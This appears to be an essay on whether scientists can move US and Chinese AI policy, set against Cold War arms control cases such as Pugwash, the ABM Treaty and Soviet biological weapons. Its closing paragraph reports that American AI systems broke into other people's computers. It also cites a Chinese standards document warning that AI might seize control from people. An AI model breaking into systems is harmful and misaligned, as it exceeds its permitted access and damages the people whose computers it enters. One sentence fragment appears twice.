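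A small group can still influence policy if the right people listen to it. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* argues that Chinese policy doesn't all come from Xi, and that prominent scholars help to inspire and frame it. Several signatories are very well connected. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, trace how the China AI Safety and Development Association was created with help from Fu Ying, Yao and Xue Lan. But Gao, who also advises the state, argued in Hong Kong against a slowdown.

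Some scientists in both countries think claims about AI are overblown. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, told the Wall Street Journal in 2024 that talk of an existential threat was "complete B.S." Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton argued in 2025 that AI is a "normal technology" whose effects will take decades to spread. The Chinese doubts in the Jamestown Foundation's *PRC Elites Voice AI Skepticism* are mostly about hype. Mei Hong of Peking University complains there that people generalise from isolated successes and promise too much. Someone who thinks current AI is overrated will probably worry less about losing control of it soon, but Mei was not talking about extreme risk, so his remarks don't show that he dismisses it.

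The surveys that separate the two countries are old or cover the wrong people, so they don't settle how common each view is. In 2016 Katja Grace and colleagues asked researchers who had published at two leading conferences when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, and 352 replied. Researchers who had studied in Asia gave this an even chance of happening within 30 years. For those who had studied in North America, the figure was 74 years. Asia includes more than China, and the survey took place six years before ChatGPT. The result still counts against the idea that Chinese researchers are slower than Americans to believe in very powerful AI.

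In April 2024 two researchers at Peking University surveyed just over 1,000 students there and at Tsinghua. Nearly 80% thought AI would do more good than harm, and about 85% wanted the government to regulate it. These views are close to the position Gao and Gong took in Hong Kong, but students at two elite universities are not the people building frontier models, and the survey had no American comparison group.

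The largest survey of AI researchers is worldwide. In 2023 Grace and colleagues heard from 2,778 people who had published at top AI venues. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would lead to human extinction, or to something similarly permanent and severe, was 5%. The team also asked some of them what speed of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35% chose slower than the current speed, 27% the current speed and 38% faster.

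The paper does not break this answer down by country, but the split is too even for one nationality to explain it. Some Chinese scientists have signed a call to ban superintelligence, and some American scientists regard the idea as nonsense. Each government would probably hear both answers if it asked its own researchers whether to slow down.

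## When have scientists brought rival governments together before?

Scientists can help their governments make a deal without agreeing on everything. In January 1964 the head of the Soviet group in the main East-West scientific dialogue thought his American colleagues were wrong about missile defence. Eight years later their governments signed a treaty that nearly banned it, though historians still argue about how much the scientists contributed. In other cases scientists with excellent contacts achieved nothing, and in the worst of these some of the Soviet Union's best biologists helped their government break a treaty.

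### How experts might change a government's mind

Haas's *Introduction* (1992) opened the journal issue that made the idea of epistemic communities well known. It defines an epistemic community as a network of professionals with recognised expertise in a field and an authoritative claim to knowledge that policymakers need. Members share values, beliefs about cause and effect, standards for judging evidence, and a policy they want governments to adopt. Physicists worried about nuclear war, for example, might all hold that avoiding it matters more than winning it and that missile defences lead the other side to build more missiles. They would settle disputes by calculating how many warheads get through, and would want a treaty that limits defences.

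Haas expects such experts to gain influence when leaders are uncertain, for instance about what a new technology will do, because leaders then turn to people who claim to know. The experts' explanation can change what a leader thinks is good for the country. If the experts then take posts in ministries, their view becomes routine and may outlast the leader. If experts in a rival country persuade its leaders of the same thing, the two governments may start to want compatible policies.

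This covers only part of what a rival needs to know. Haas says the experts describe physical and social processes, and he excludes guesses about other people's intentions. In the racing games described earlier, such experts could tell two governments how likely an accident is, but not whether the other side would hold back. In *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile*, a long case study on the Effective Altruism Forum, Rani looks at a second way unofficial talks could help. People who meet repeatedly may come to trust each other, which may make each side more confident that the other will keep its word.

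Haas concluded that expert networks influence the form of a policy, but that how far states follow the experts' wishes still depends largely on the distribution of power. In the same journal issue, G. John Ikenberry studied the economists who planned the post-war economy and found that experts could agree only on matters outside political conflict. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, complained that the idea had hardly developed and that most researchers had studied single cases, usually groups of scientists. Such studies can show that experts sometimes influence policy, but not how often.

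Accounts of nuclear arms control disagree about where the experts did their work. *The emergence of cooperation* (Adler, 1992) describes an American community that worked out the theory of arms control at home. The US government chose the community's ideas as the basis for negotiating with Moscow, and the ideas then spread to the Soviet Union. This community was made up of several factions with common rivals, so experts may not need to be very united to have an effect.

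Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces* (1999) gives more credit to direct contact between scientists and doctors on the two sides, which brought new information and arguments into a closed society. The effect depended on the Soviet system, in which outsiders found it very hard to reach decision-makers, but few people could block a leader once he was convinced. In *The paradox of state strength*, Evangelista (1995) found that when the system opened up after 1989, campaigners were freer to promote their policies but less successful in getting them adopted. If this is right, a Chinese scientist who convinces Xi may achieve more than an American scientist who convinces a president, because the president still has to deal with Congress.

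### Pugwash and the test ban of 1963

In 1955 the philosopher Bertrand Russell and the physicist Albert Einstein called on scientists to meet and discuss the danger of nuclear war. Two years later, 22 scientists from both sides of the Cold War met in Pugwash, a village in Nova Scotia. Cyrus Eaton, a Canadian-American businessman, paid for the meeting. The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs have continued since. Rani reports that when they began, Soviet and American scientists had almost no other opportunity to talk about nuclear policy.

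Nuclear testing was the obvious first subject because tests in the atmosphere spread radioactive fallout around the world. In 1958 the American chemist Linus Pauling presented the United Nations with a petition against the tests from thousands of scientists. The American and Soviet governments said they were willing to stop testing, but they could not agree on how to detect secret underground tests, since a small underground explosion can look much like an earthquake.

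In January 1960 Joseph Rotblat, the physicist who ran Pugwash, wrote to Moscow to suggest a meeting in Geneva that would help settle the technical disagreements in the official talks. According to letters Evangelista found in the Communist Party's archives, the president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences had to ask the Party's Central Committee for permission to send a delegation, and the Party's Secretariat took up the question seven weeks after Rotblat wrote. In theory Soviet scientists came to Pugwash as individuals, but they needed the Party's consent to attend.

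At a Pugwash meeting in London in September 1962, American and Soviet scientists suggested placing sealed, automatic seismic stations in each country, so that fewer foreign inspectors would have to visit. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, adopted the idea that December, offering three stations and two or three inspections a year. President John F. Kennedy's government wanted more of both. Khrushchev felt cheated, because he had gathered from private conversations that three inspections would be enough. One of those conversations was between a Soviet scientist and Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, whose unofficial remarks could easily sound like offers because he worked for the president.

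In the summer of 1963 the US and Soviet governments gave up on banning underground tests and agreed to ban tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Each side could detect those with its own instruments, so the Partial Test Ban Treaty did not need the automatic stations or inspectors. Scientists had made the public and the leaders aware of fallout and had narrowed the technical dispute, but had not resolved it. Both countries carried out more tests underground after 1963 than they had conducted in total before then.

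The timing also suggests that the politics mattered more than the science. In 1959 President Dwight Eisenhower proposed a ban limited to the atmosphere, and Khrushchev refused it. By 1963 Khrushchev and Kennedy had been through the Cuban missile crisis, and Khrushchev was quarrelling openly with China, which opposed the treaty. In *Unarmed Forces*, a review of Evangelista's book, Abrams (2001) gives the scientists more credit, and thinks Evangelista makes a powerful case for their influence on Soviet policy.

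### Missile defence and the treaty of 1972

American scientists' best-known attempt at persuasion concerned anti-ballistic missiles, which destroy incoming missiles in flight. The scientists thought that building even a defensive shield would speed up the arms race and make a crisis more dangerous.

Suppose two rivals each have 1,000 warheads, and one builds a shield that can stop 300. The other's cheapest response is to build more warheads until enough can get through again, so both sides have spent a great deal and neither is safer. The shield would matter most in a crisis, because it could give its owner a reason to attack first. If the owner waits to be attacked, 700 warheads get through. If it attacks first and destroys four-fifths of the enemy's warheads, only 200 are left to fire back, and the shield stops them all. Without the shield, those 200 would destroy the attacker's cities,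 so neither side could gain by attacking first.

Most Soviet scientists had not thought about defence in this way. The Soviet military still planned to strike first if an American attack seemed imminent. Evangelista, Clavarino and colleagues point out in *Article Review Forum No. 852* (2019) that even the Soviet participants in Pugwash did not at first accept the logic of mutual destruction. Rani reports that the head of the Soviet delegation was deeply sceptical when American scientists presented the argument in January 1964, but had become more sympathetic by the end of the year. Two Americans who knew him attributed the change to informal meetings in between.

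These smaller meetings seem to have mattered more than the conferences. Participants at the 1960 Pugwash conference in Moscow suggested a separate Soviet-American study group on arms control, and the Harvard biochemist Paul Doty led its American side from 1962 until it ended in 1975. Kubbig (1996), in *Communicators in the Cold War*, argues that the large conferences were a good place to meet but that scientists needed smaller, more regular groups to affect policy. Participants used technical arguments to discuss whether missile defences were feasible and desirable, but they were also discussing the political question of how the two countries wanted to live with each other.

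Soviet leaders took longer to persuade. At a summit in June 1967, the US defence secretary, Robert McNamara, argued against missile defence to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, who indignantly defended the morality of shielding one's own people. But when formal talks on strategic weapons opened in November 1969, Soviet negotiators were interested in limiting defences. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 allowed each country only two defended sites, and the two countries reduced the limit to one in 1974. The United States withdrew from the treaty in 2002.

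### Seismometers in Kazakhstan

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty that limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. According to The Montreal Review's *The Perfect as the Enemy of the Good*, it took effect only in 1990, after the Soviet Union under Mikhail Gorbachev dropped its objection to thorough verification. A private experiment helped show that such verification was possible.

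Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests in August 1985 and invited the United States to do the same. President Ronald Reagan's administration declined, partly because it doubted that anyone could detect Soviet cheating. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, decided to find out whether cheating could be detected. In May 1986 its physicist Thomas Cochran agreed with Evgeny Velikhov to put seismic stations near each country's main test site. Velikhov was a vice-president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences and advised Gorbachev.

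By July, American seismologists had instruments running in Kazakhstan, within about 200 kilometres of the Semipalatinsk test site. Gaining access was an achievement, because Moscow had long treated foreign monitoring stations as a cover for spying. The seismologists found that the region's rock carried vibrations from small explosions very well, so stations inside the Soviet Union could detect much smaller tests than stations abroad.

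The project could not record nuclear explosions at Semipalatinsk. The Soviet Union was not testing in 1986, and after it resumed tests in February 1987, the Soviet side made the Americans switch off their instruments during explosions. The Reagan administration did little to help, and Soviet scientists had trouble visiting the American sites. Still, the scientists showed that the equipment worked and that a Soviet leader would let foreigners operate it near his most secret installations. In 1988 the governments ran an official experiment in which each measured an explosion at the other's test site, and in 1990 they agreed on the verification rules that brought the 1974 treaty into force.

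The NRDC project is the strongest of the three successes, because the scientists did something neither government had done and both governments could see the result. It did not settle the argument in Washington over nuclear testing, though, and the Senate rejected a complete test ban in 1999.

### When scientists failed

Scientists largely wrote the plan behind the first attempt to control nuclear weapons. In early 1946 a panel that included the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the atomic bomb, advised the US government to support a new international authority. The authority would own or manage every dangerous stage of nuclear work, from uranium mines to enrichment plants, so any country caught running its own enrichment plant would plainly be cheating. President Harry Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan. In June 1946 Baruch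 added automatic punishment for violators, which no member of the UN Security Council could veto.

Under the Baruch Plan, the United States would give up its bombs only after the system of control was working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. Neither side compromised, and the plan failed in the United Nations after a vote in December 1946 in which the Soviet Union abstained.

In the autumn of 1946 a UN committee of scientists, including Soviet members, reported unanimously that it found no scientific reason to think effective control of atomic energy was impossible. But Joseph Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a Soviet bomb, which succeeded in 1949. Oppenheimer and his colleagues could reach the US government, while no Soviet physicist was in a position to tell Stalin that he should do without a bomb.

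Soviet biologists had influence with their leaders, and some used it to promote biological weapons. The American programme ended in 1969, when President Richard Nixon renounced such weapons. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who knew Nixon's national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, had argued that a country with nuclear weapons had little use for biological ones, and that developing them would only encourage poorer enemies to do the same. Nixon's decision cleared the way for the 1972 convention, signed by the Soviet Union, that banned biological weapons.

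At about the same time, Yuri Ovchinnikov, a young molecular biologist and later a vice-president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, was urging the leadership to apply the new techniques of genetics to weapons. The government set up Biopreparat, an ostensibly civilian organisation that hid much of the work and eventually employed tens of thousands of people. Ovchinnikov probably acted partly to get money for his field. The Soviet authorities had suppressed genetics for a generation, and biologists could now catch up with military funding.

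Contact between scientists even helped the deception for a time. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet doctors told foreign colleagues that the victims had eaten infected meat. Meselson and others found this plausible and, with no way to check it, passed it on in good faith. After the Soviet Union collapsed, he led a team to the city, and in 1994 the team published evidence that the wind had carried the spores from the plant.

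The third failure involved an exchange that American nuclear weapons laboratories began with their Chinese counterparts in the mid-1990s. The scientists worked on arms control and on guarding and accounting for nuclear material, which both governments wanted to protect from theft. They avoided weapon design. In 1998 they set up a joint demonstration of these safeguards at an institute in Beijing.

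By then a US House committee chaired by Christopher Cox was investigating Chinese espionage. Its public report, in May 1999, accused China of stealing information on America's most advanced warheads. That March, the Los Alamos laboratory had dismissed one of its scientists, Wen Ho Lee, amid suspicions that he had spied for China. Prosecutors charged him with 59 counts of mishandling secret information but never with espionage, and he spent nine months in jail, mostly in solitary confinement. In 2000 he pleaded guilty to one count, and the judge apologised for how the government had treated him.

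The exchange ended, although nobody showed that China had obtained the warhead information through it. A group of experts at Stanford University criticised the Cox report for errors and weak reasoning, but laboratory managers could hardly defend friendly visits to people whom Congress was accusing of theft. Unofficial talks between the two countries' academies of sciences continued in later years, perhaps because academies do not hold weapons secrets.

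Scientists supported a set of American programmes with Russia in the 1990s. *Hard Problems, Soft Answers*, a study of these programmes, finds that many showed promise and then faltered, which people usually blame on high-level politics and changing national interests.

, finds that many of them showed promise and then faltered, and that people usually blame high-level politics and changing national interests.

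### Did the scientists change anyone's mind?

Rani breaks the story of the ABM Treaty into four steps: American scientists came to fear missile defences, they convinced Soviet scientists, the Soviet scientists told their leaders, and the leaders agreed to a limit. The evidence is good for the first two steps but thin for the last two, because there is very little record of what advice Soviet leaders received. *Pugwash literature review* (Rubinson, 2019) also lists the privacy of the conferences among the obstacles to research on Pugwash.

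Evangelista points out that scientists from Pugwash had personal and institutional ties to Leonid Brezhnev, who led the Soviet Union from 1964, and to his arms control advisers. He thinks only the scientists' argument gave the leaders a decisive reason to limit missile defences. But Brezhnev also badly wanted an arms control agreement. If his technical advisers had told him that missile defences wouldn't work, he could have given them up and lost almost nothing, whether or not he thought them dangerous. Rani considers the two explanations about equally likely.

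Kosygin's reaction in 1967 slightly weakens the case that the scientists influenced Moscow. Three years after the head of the Soviet delegation had begun to accept their argument, the premier either had not heard it or did not accept it. Shortly afterwards the United States decided to build its own missile defence, which gave Moscow a more pressing reason to negotiate. Kubbig still credits Pugwash and Doty's group with a major part in radically changing Moscow's position.

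Some of the evidence for scientists' influence comes from people who had an interest in making it look large. Evangelista describes a 1972 report by Mikhail Millionshchikov, head of the Soviet Pugwash group, as particularly valuable, but Millionshchikov wrote it to justify continued government support for the group.

In a similar dispute about the 1980s, Brooks and Wohlforth (2000) argue in *Power, Globalization, and the End of the Cold War* that scholars had underestimated how much economic decline constrained Soviet leaders. They reason that the more clearly a crisis points to one response, the less it matters who suggested it. They therefore look at Soviet hardliners, who felt the same economic pressure as Gorbachev but resisted the new ideas. If even hardliners accepted the need to retreat, economic pressure may have been enough to cause the retreat on its own. They conclude that the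 influence of ideas largely reflected changing material conditions.

Economic decline explains why Gorbachev wanted to spend less on the arms race, but it doesn't explain as well why he let American seismologists set up near a test site, since a poor government can stop testing without inviting anyone in. Haas's distinction fits both cases. Leaders had their own reasons for wanting an agreement, and scientists influenced what it covered and whether the other side would trust it.

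### What the successful cases had in common

| Case | Access to leaders | Leaders' own reason to agree | Way to check | Protection for the scientists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial test ban, 1963 | Good on both sides | Fear after the Cuban crisis | Each side's own instruments | Partial |
| ABM Treaty, 1972 | Good on both sides | Cost, and Brezhnev's wish for a deal | Satellites | Partial |
| Seismic stations, 1986 | Good in Moscow, poor in Washington | Gorbachev wanted to end testing | The stations themselves | Good in Moscow |
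| Baruch Plan, 1946 | Good in Washington only | None for Stalin | Foreign control of plants, which Stalin rejected | None in Moscow |
| Biological weapons, from 1972 | Good, but Ovchinnikov used it to promote weapons | Soviet leaders had reason to cheat | None | None for anyone who objected |
| US-China laboratories, 1990s | Limited | Modest | Possible for nuclear materials | None once the spying charges began |

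These cases are a small and uneven sample. Researchers study Pugwash because it is famous, and a commenter on Rani's essay who works on the history of arms control warns against choosing cases for their outcomes. The pattern is plausible, but nobody can calculate odds from it.

Access to leaders did not guarantee agreement. In 1967 two Frenchmen connected with Pugwash carried messages from Washington to Hanoi, and one of them, Raymond Aubrac, was a personal friend of the North Vietnamese leader, Ho Chi Minh. But neither government was ready to make the concessions the other wanted, and the war went on. The leaders' own reasons to agree therefore look more important than the scientists' connections. Rani reaches much the same view and thinks that if the scientists succeeded on missile defence, it was because leaders were already inclined to limit it.

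Even the successful efforts drew charges of disloyalty. In 1961 the staff of a US Senate subcommittee published an investigation of Pugwash. The group's harshest American critics called it a Communist front, while Soviet hardliners accused it of serving Western imperialism. Evangelista and colleagues report that in the early 1960s the State Department barred some official arms control advisers from pursuing separate contacts with Soviet scientists through Pugwash.

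Official approval gave participants the best protection, but it made it harder for them to act independently. American participants sometimes stayed in close touch with the White House because this made them more credible in Moscow, though they were supposed to speak only for themselves. Chinese participants had much less choice, because their government controlled the delegation and used it to pursue state interests. Chinese scientists stopped attending around 1960 and returned only in 1985. An American who talks to a Chinese scientist with official backing may reach the Chinese government, but may also hear only what that government wants to say.

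Kubbig thought in 1996 that relations between the United States and China strikingly resembled those between the United States and the Soviet Union in the early 1960s. He recommended quiet, long-term scientific contact, though he expected the two sides to struggle to identify common interests. In 1999, spying charges ended the exchange between American and Chinese laboratories.

### Where AI differs

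In the 1960s governments paid for most nuclear research and owned its results. A physicist who had worked on weapons could leave for a university and still understand them well enough to advise a president. The newest AI systems belong to companies, and outside scientists, including most of those in today's AI dialogues, see only what the companies choose to show them. The NRDC could borrow seismologists from universities and record vibrations in the ground, but an environmental group would need the owner's permission to put a comparable instrument in a data centre. The owner would have to consider competitors as well as spies.

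Access to leaders has also shifted toward company executives. In September 2026, Trump made an agreement on AI safety with the heads of six technology companies. They know more about frontier models than professors do, but they also have products to sell, so a president may reasonably wonder which of their warnings serve their business.

Commercial interests make restraint harder with AI than it was with missile defence. Companies earned money from missile defence too, but the government was their only customer, and the ABM Treaty largely closed the market. AI has customers throughout the economy, so limiting its development would hurt companies, their investors and the politicians who depend on growth. Ovchinnikov's career is a warning, because he promoted dangerous work partly to fund his science, and AI researchers have a far larger source of funds.

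The nuclear scientists also told leaders that a missile shield would leave its owner less safe, which reduced the temptation to build one first. Warnings about losing control of AI can increase the temptation to build it first, because they also make the technology look more powerful.

One advantage of private ownership is that a chief executive who becomes worried can delay a model without waiting for a treaty, as Amodei did when he postponed training Anthropic's next one. Physicists had no such authority over missiles. How long Amodei can continue the delay depends on whether OpenAI, Google and the Chinese developers do the same.

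## Have scientists moved the two governments on AI?

Scientists and scholars have supplied some of the language the two governments use about AI, and have kept meeting when officials were not. It is much harder to show that they have changed a government decision. A strong case would have to establish that the idea appeared in experts' papers before officials took it up, identify who carried it to someone with power, and offer some sign that this changed what the government did. On AI, the papers are easy to find and some of the messengers are known, but neither government has published records that would reveal whether a leader had a change of mind.

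### How researchers reach officials in Beijing

Chinese researchers mostly reach the leadership by invitation. At the Politburo's study sessions, a specialist lectures the Party's two dozen or so most senior members, and then Xi speaks. Gao Wen, who argued in Hong Kong against a slowdown, gave the lecture on AI in October 2018. Zheng Nanning, an engineer at Xi'an Jiaotong University, gave the next AI lecture on 25 April 2025, and Xi said afterwards that AI brought unprecedented risks and opportunities. State media publish Xi's remarks but not the lectures, so outsiders cannot tell whether Zheng gave Xi the idea or Party staff had told Zheng what to cover.

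Letters from Xi are another sign of favour. In June 2024 he replied to a letter from Andrew Yao about Yao's 20 years of teaching at Tsinghua. In the published text, Xi praised Yao's teaching and asked him to train more innovative scientists. He did not mention the dangers of AI, though some foreign commentators took the reply as a hint that he shared Yao's fears, since Yao had signed the red lines in Beijing three months earlier. The reply shows that Yao has standing with Xi, which would matter if Yao chose to use it.

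Committees give scientists a more regular way to influence policy. In 2019 China's Ministry of Science and Technology set up an expert committee on AI governance, chaired by Xue Lan of Tsinghua, with Zeng Yi among its members. The committee wrote a set of principles that year and ethical norms in 2021, so its scientists clearly influenced the wording of these official documents.

China also has a network of institutes that represents it abroad on AI safety, the China AI Safety and Development Association, which first appeared around the Paris summit in February 2025. MIRI lists Xue Lan, Zeng and Yao among the association's leaders. The network brings together existing bodies, including Tsinghua and a think tank under the industry ministry, and has no regulatory power. It gives foreigners a point of contact for discussing AI safety with China, but it is less clear how much unsolicited advice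 its members can give their own government.

In July 2023, Zeng warned the UN Security Council that AI could eventually cause human extinction. At the same meeting, China's ambassador, Zhang Jun, called for a stop button for AI. Zhang had presumably written his speech before he heard Zeng's, so the similarity does not show that Zeng persuaded him. But a Chinese scientist could evidently give the Council this warning without embarrassing Beijing.

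### How researchers reach officials in Washington

American researchers have more ways to influence their government than Chinese researchers do, but the effect of each is less certain. In 2018, Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), chaired by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. Its members included Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientist, and Jason Matheny, who took a White House post in 2021. Such commissions bring technical experts and future officials together for two or three years.

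Scientists have also testified to Congress, as Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Dario Amodei did in July 2023 before a Senate subcommittee led by Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley. Their testimony may have helped convince Hawley that AI was dangerous, but it did not persuade him to negotiate with Beijing about it.

Inside the government, the main technical body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models under voluntary agreements with American developers. Its best-known work on Chinese AI compared DeepSeek's safeguards unfavourably with those of American models. The centre belongs to the Commerce Department, whose head Bessent has been fighting, and he will need the department's help if the two governments ever exchange test methods.

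Company heads have the best access at present, as Trump's September accord with six of them showed. The remaining route is former officials, who move between government, think tanks and laboratories. Tarun Chhabra, who helped lead the American delegation in Geneva, later went to work for Anthropic. Ryan Hass handled China at the White House under Obama and now directs the China centre at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank that has run the longest of the unofficial dialogues on AI.

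### The talks between the two sides

Brookings and Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) began their Track 2 dialogue in Beijing in October 2019. Fu Ying, a former vice-minister, led the Chinese side, and John Allen, a retired Marine general who was then president of Brookings, led the American side. After keeping the talks confidential for 15 months, they described the first three rounds in *Together, The U.S. And China Can Reduce The Risks From AI* (Fu and Allen, 2020). The participants discussed whether some targets should be off limits to AI weapons, how much human oversight such weapons need, what data should not be used to train them, and what norms the two countries might promote. The Chinese side proposed grading weapons on five levels, from semi-automated to fully automated.

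The two teams soon found that they meant different things by the same terms, so they began a glossary. At the ninth round, in Munich in February 2024, they took up the first six terms, including "autonomous weapons systems". According to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*, they set the two governments' published definitions side by side rather than looking for a shared one. The comparison was sensible because Beijing's definition is unusually narrow. In a paper for UN talks in 2018, China counted a weapon as an unacceptable autonomous one only if, among other things, nobody could stop it once it had started. Under that definition, Beijing could support a ban that would affect almost no weapon anybody is building, and an American negotiator who did not know the definition might think the two sides had reached a major agreement.

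The dialogue had held 14 rounds by June 2026, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026). Two of the dialogue's Chinese participants, Xiao and Zhu, wrote in *Opportunities in Dialogues Regarding AI* that discussions between 2019 and 2024 "progressed haltingly" as trust between the countries declined. Hass gives a similar account in Brookings' podcast *From Geneva* (2026), saying that some meetings seemed to achieve nothing, and then one would achieve a good deal.

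His guest, R. David Edelman of MIT, another former official and a regular in the dialogue, said serving officials rely on outsiders to scope out ideas because they have no time for "100-hour dialogues" or 50-page studies. Governments also keep "total deniability", he said, because they can pick up an idea that works and disown one that does not. That deniability makes the dialogue's influence hard to measure, since it hides the cases in which a government did pick something up.

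Siddiqui, Loke and colleagues (2025) note in *Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance* that the number of Track 2 dialogues has grown since 2023. The best known are the scientists' meetings that produced the red lines, but other groups have held talks too. The Financial Times reported in January 2024 that staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian company Cohere had met Chinese experts in Geneva twice in 2023. The Shaikh Group, a private mediation organisation that works mainly in the Middle East, arranged the meetings.

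Former secretary of state Henry Kissinger was a separate channel between the governments. He met Xi in Beijing in July 2023, and that October he and the Harvard political scientist Graham Allison urged Biden and Xi, in Foreign Affairs, to discuss the dangers of AI when they next met. A month later, at Woodside, the presidents agreed to hold talks on AI. The timing is consistent with Kissinger having persuaded Xi, but at most he probably made it easier for Xi to accept something Washington already wanted. The Biden administration had been seeking an understanding about AI and nuclear weapons since before his trip, and public accounts of the July meeting deal mainly with Taiwan and general relations.

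### The nuclear statement of 2024

Track 2 participants' strongest claim to have influenced the governments concerns the statement Biden and Xi endorsed in Lima, that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* credits five years of dialogue between Brookings and Tsinghua with laying the groundwork. At an event two months after Lima, Brookings (2025) said it was proud that the presidents had endorsed a principle its dialogue participants had already agreed on. Whether the idea appeared first in Track 2 papers depends on which papers are counted.

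| Date | Who | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| December 2020 | Fu and Allen | Reported agreement on human oversight of AI weapons, with no rule about nuclear launch |
| March 2021 | NSCAI | Urged Washington to affirm that only humans can authorise nuclear use, and to seek the same pledge from Russia and China |
| 2022 | US government | Put human control in its Nuclear Posture Review |
| June 2023 | Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser | Announced that Washington would seek a global accord on the point |
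| January 2024 | Graham Webster and Ryan Hass | Proposed it as an early win for the official talks with China |
| April 2024 | Brookings and Tsinghua | Reported that their experts agreed on it |
| May 2024 | Chinese delegation in Geneva | Did not accept it |
| November 2024 | Biden and Xi | Endorsed it in Lima |

The proposal to seek a Chinese pledge against automating launch decisions came from a semi-official American commission before any Track 2 group published it. NSCAI's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare* argued that, although nobody could verify such a pledge, a country that believed its rivals were not automating their launch decisions would have less reason to automate its own. The idea was American policy by June 2023, when Sullivan gave the speech reported in Deccan Herald's *US will try to bring China into arms control talks*. When Webster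 and Hass suggested it in Brookings' *A roadmap for a US-China AI dialogue*, they were recommending that American officials pursue an existing aim in a new setting. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment did the same in Axios' *What U.S.–China cooperation on AI could look like* (2024), where he called it "not a huge sacrifice".

Washington did not need persuading that autonomous systems should be kept away from launch decisions, so any influence must have been on Beijing. The evidence for that is mixed. Chinese experts with good official connections had accepted the principle by April 2024, but their government's delegation did not accept it at talks in Geneva a month later. Chhabra told a conference in June that China did not agree with it, according to The Washington Times (2024). The experts' agreement had not settled the matter for the Chinese government, and may not have reached the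 diplomats who went to Geneva. Hass calls those talks "shambolic" because the two sides arrived with different ideas of the agenda.

Sullivan has described part of what changed between May and November. In *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, Sullivan (2026) writes that the sentence agreed in Lima took more than a year to negotiate. Chinese officials were sceptical of American proposals for reducing risk, and Russia had opposed similar wording in multilateral bodies, so Beijing would have to publicly differ from Moscow. The negotiation must therefore have begun by the autumn of 2023, before Brookings had reported any agreement on nuclear launches. Sullivan calls Track 2 talks valuable but says there is no substitute for contact between governments, and he does not credit the talks with the sentence. He led the official effort and has his own reasons to stress its importance.

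There is fair evidence that Track 2 talks helped bring about the commitment, but only poor evidence that the idea came from them. The experts' agreement may have persuaded American officials that China could agree, and so kept them trying after Geneva. The American NSCAI had interpreted the dialogue similarly in 2021, when it noted that Chinese experts' active part in Track 2 talks was potentially a signal that Beijing wanted formal ones. No Chinese official has publicly explained why Beijing changed its position, though such an account would settle much of the question.

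### How "loss of control" got into Chinese policy

In the second case, scientists' words certainly reached official documents. It is less certain that their meaning came too.

| Date | Source | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| July 2017 | The State Council's AI development plan | AI should be "safe, reliable and controllable" |
| October 2018 | Xi, after Gao's lecture | The same formula |
| September 2021 | Xue Lan's expert committee, in its ethical norms | AI should always remain under human control, and people may stop it at any time |
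| October 2023 | Global AI Governance Initiative | AI should always remain under human control |
| September 2024 | Cybersecurity standards committee | AI might one day try to seize control from people |
| April 2025 | Xi, after Zheng's lecture | A system of technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response |
| July 2026 | Xi in Shanghai | Measures "to forestall loss of control" |

The 2021 entry is the best evidence of scientific influence. A committee of experts advising a ministry told Chinese developers to keep AI under human control two years before the government told other countries to do so. The committee's chair later signed two of the scientists' joint statements, and Zeng, another member, signed three. The foreign ministry, and then Xi, took up the committee's phrase.

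Another explanation for the spread of "controllable" is that it was already a stock word in Chinese technology policy. The formula from April 2025, which Xi repeated in Shanghai, resembles the emergency preparedness that scientists had requested in Venice seven months earlier. But the fifth chapter of China's Cybersecurity Law, in force since 2017, is called "Monitoring, Early Warning and Emergency Response", and a Party drafter could have taken the wording from there without knowing about the scientists' request.

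The older formulas do not explain the move from "controllable" to "loss of control". Officials had used "controllable" for a quality that a good product should have, whereas "loss of control" is an event, the one Yao and Zeng had been warning about. Rebecca Arcesati, writing in DigiChina's *Forum*, is cautious about how much Xi meant by it. Xiaomeng Lu offers a competing explanation there. She argues that as Chinese models approach the frontier, Beijing has to engage with internationally shared concerns if it wants to be credible as a leader in AI. She mentions the more than 200 AI researchers and former heads of state who called in 2025 for binding red lines. Foreign scientists may thus have influenced Beijing because it wanted to impress them, whether or not any Chinese scientist persuaded Xi.

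There is a strong case that scientists have influenced the governments' vocabulary on AI, but only a weak one that they have influenced priorities. China's compulsory tests still deal mostly with the content of a model's output, and Gao, who has perhaps the longest record of any Chinese adviser in addressing the leadership on AI, thinks development should come first.

### The incident channel and the summer of 2026

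The third outcome is the most recent and has the most possible causes. On 20 September, after meeting He Lifeng in New York, Bessent said that the United States had proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). By 25 September, the presidents had agreed to create it. Several American AI systems had broken into other people's computers since the May summit, when the presidents had promised only a dialogue.

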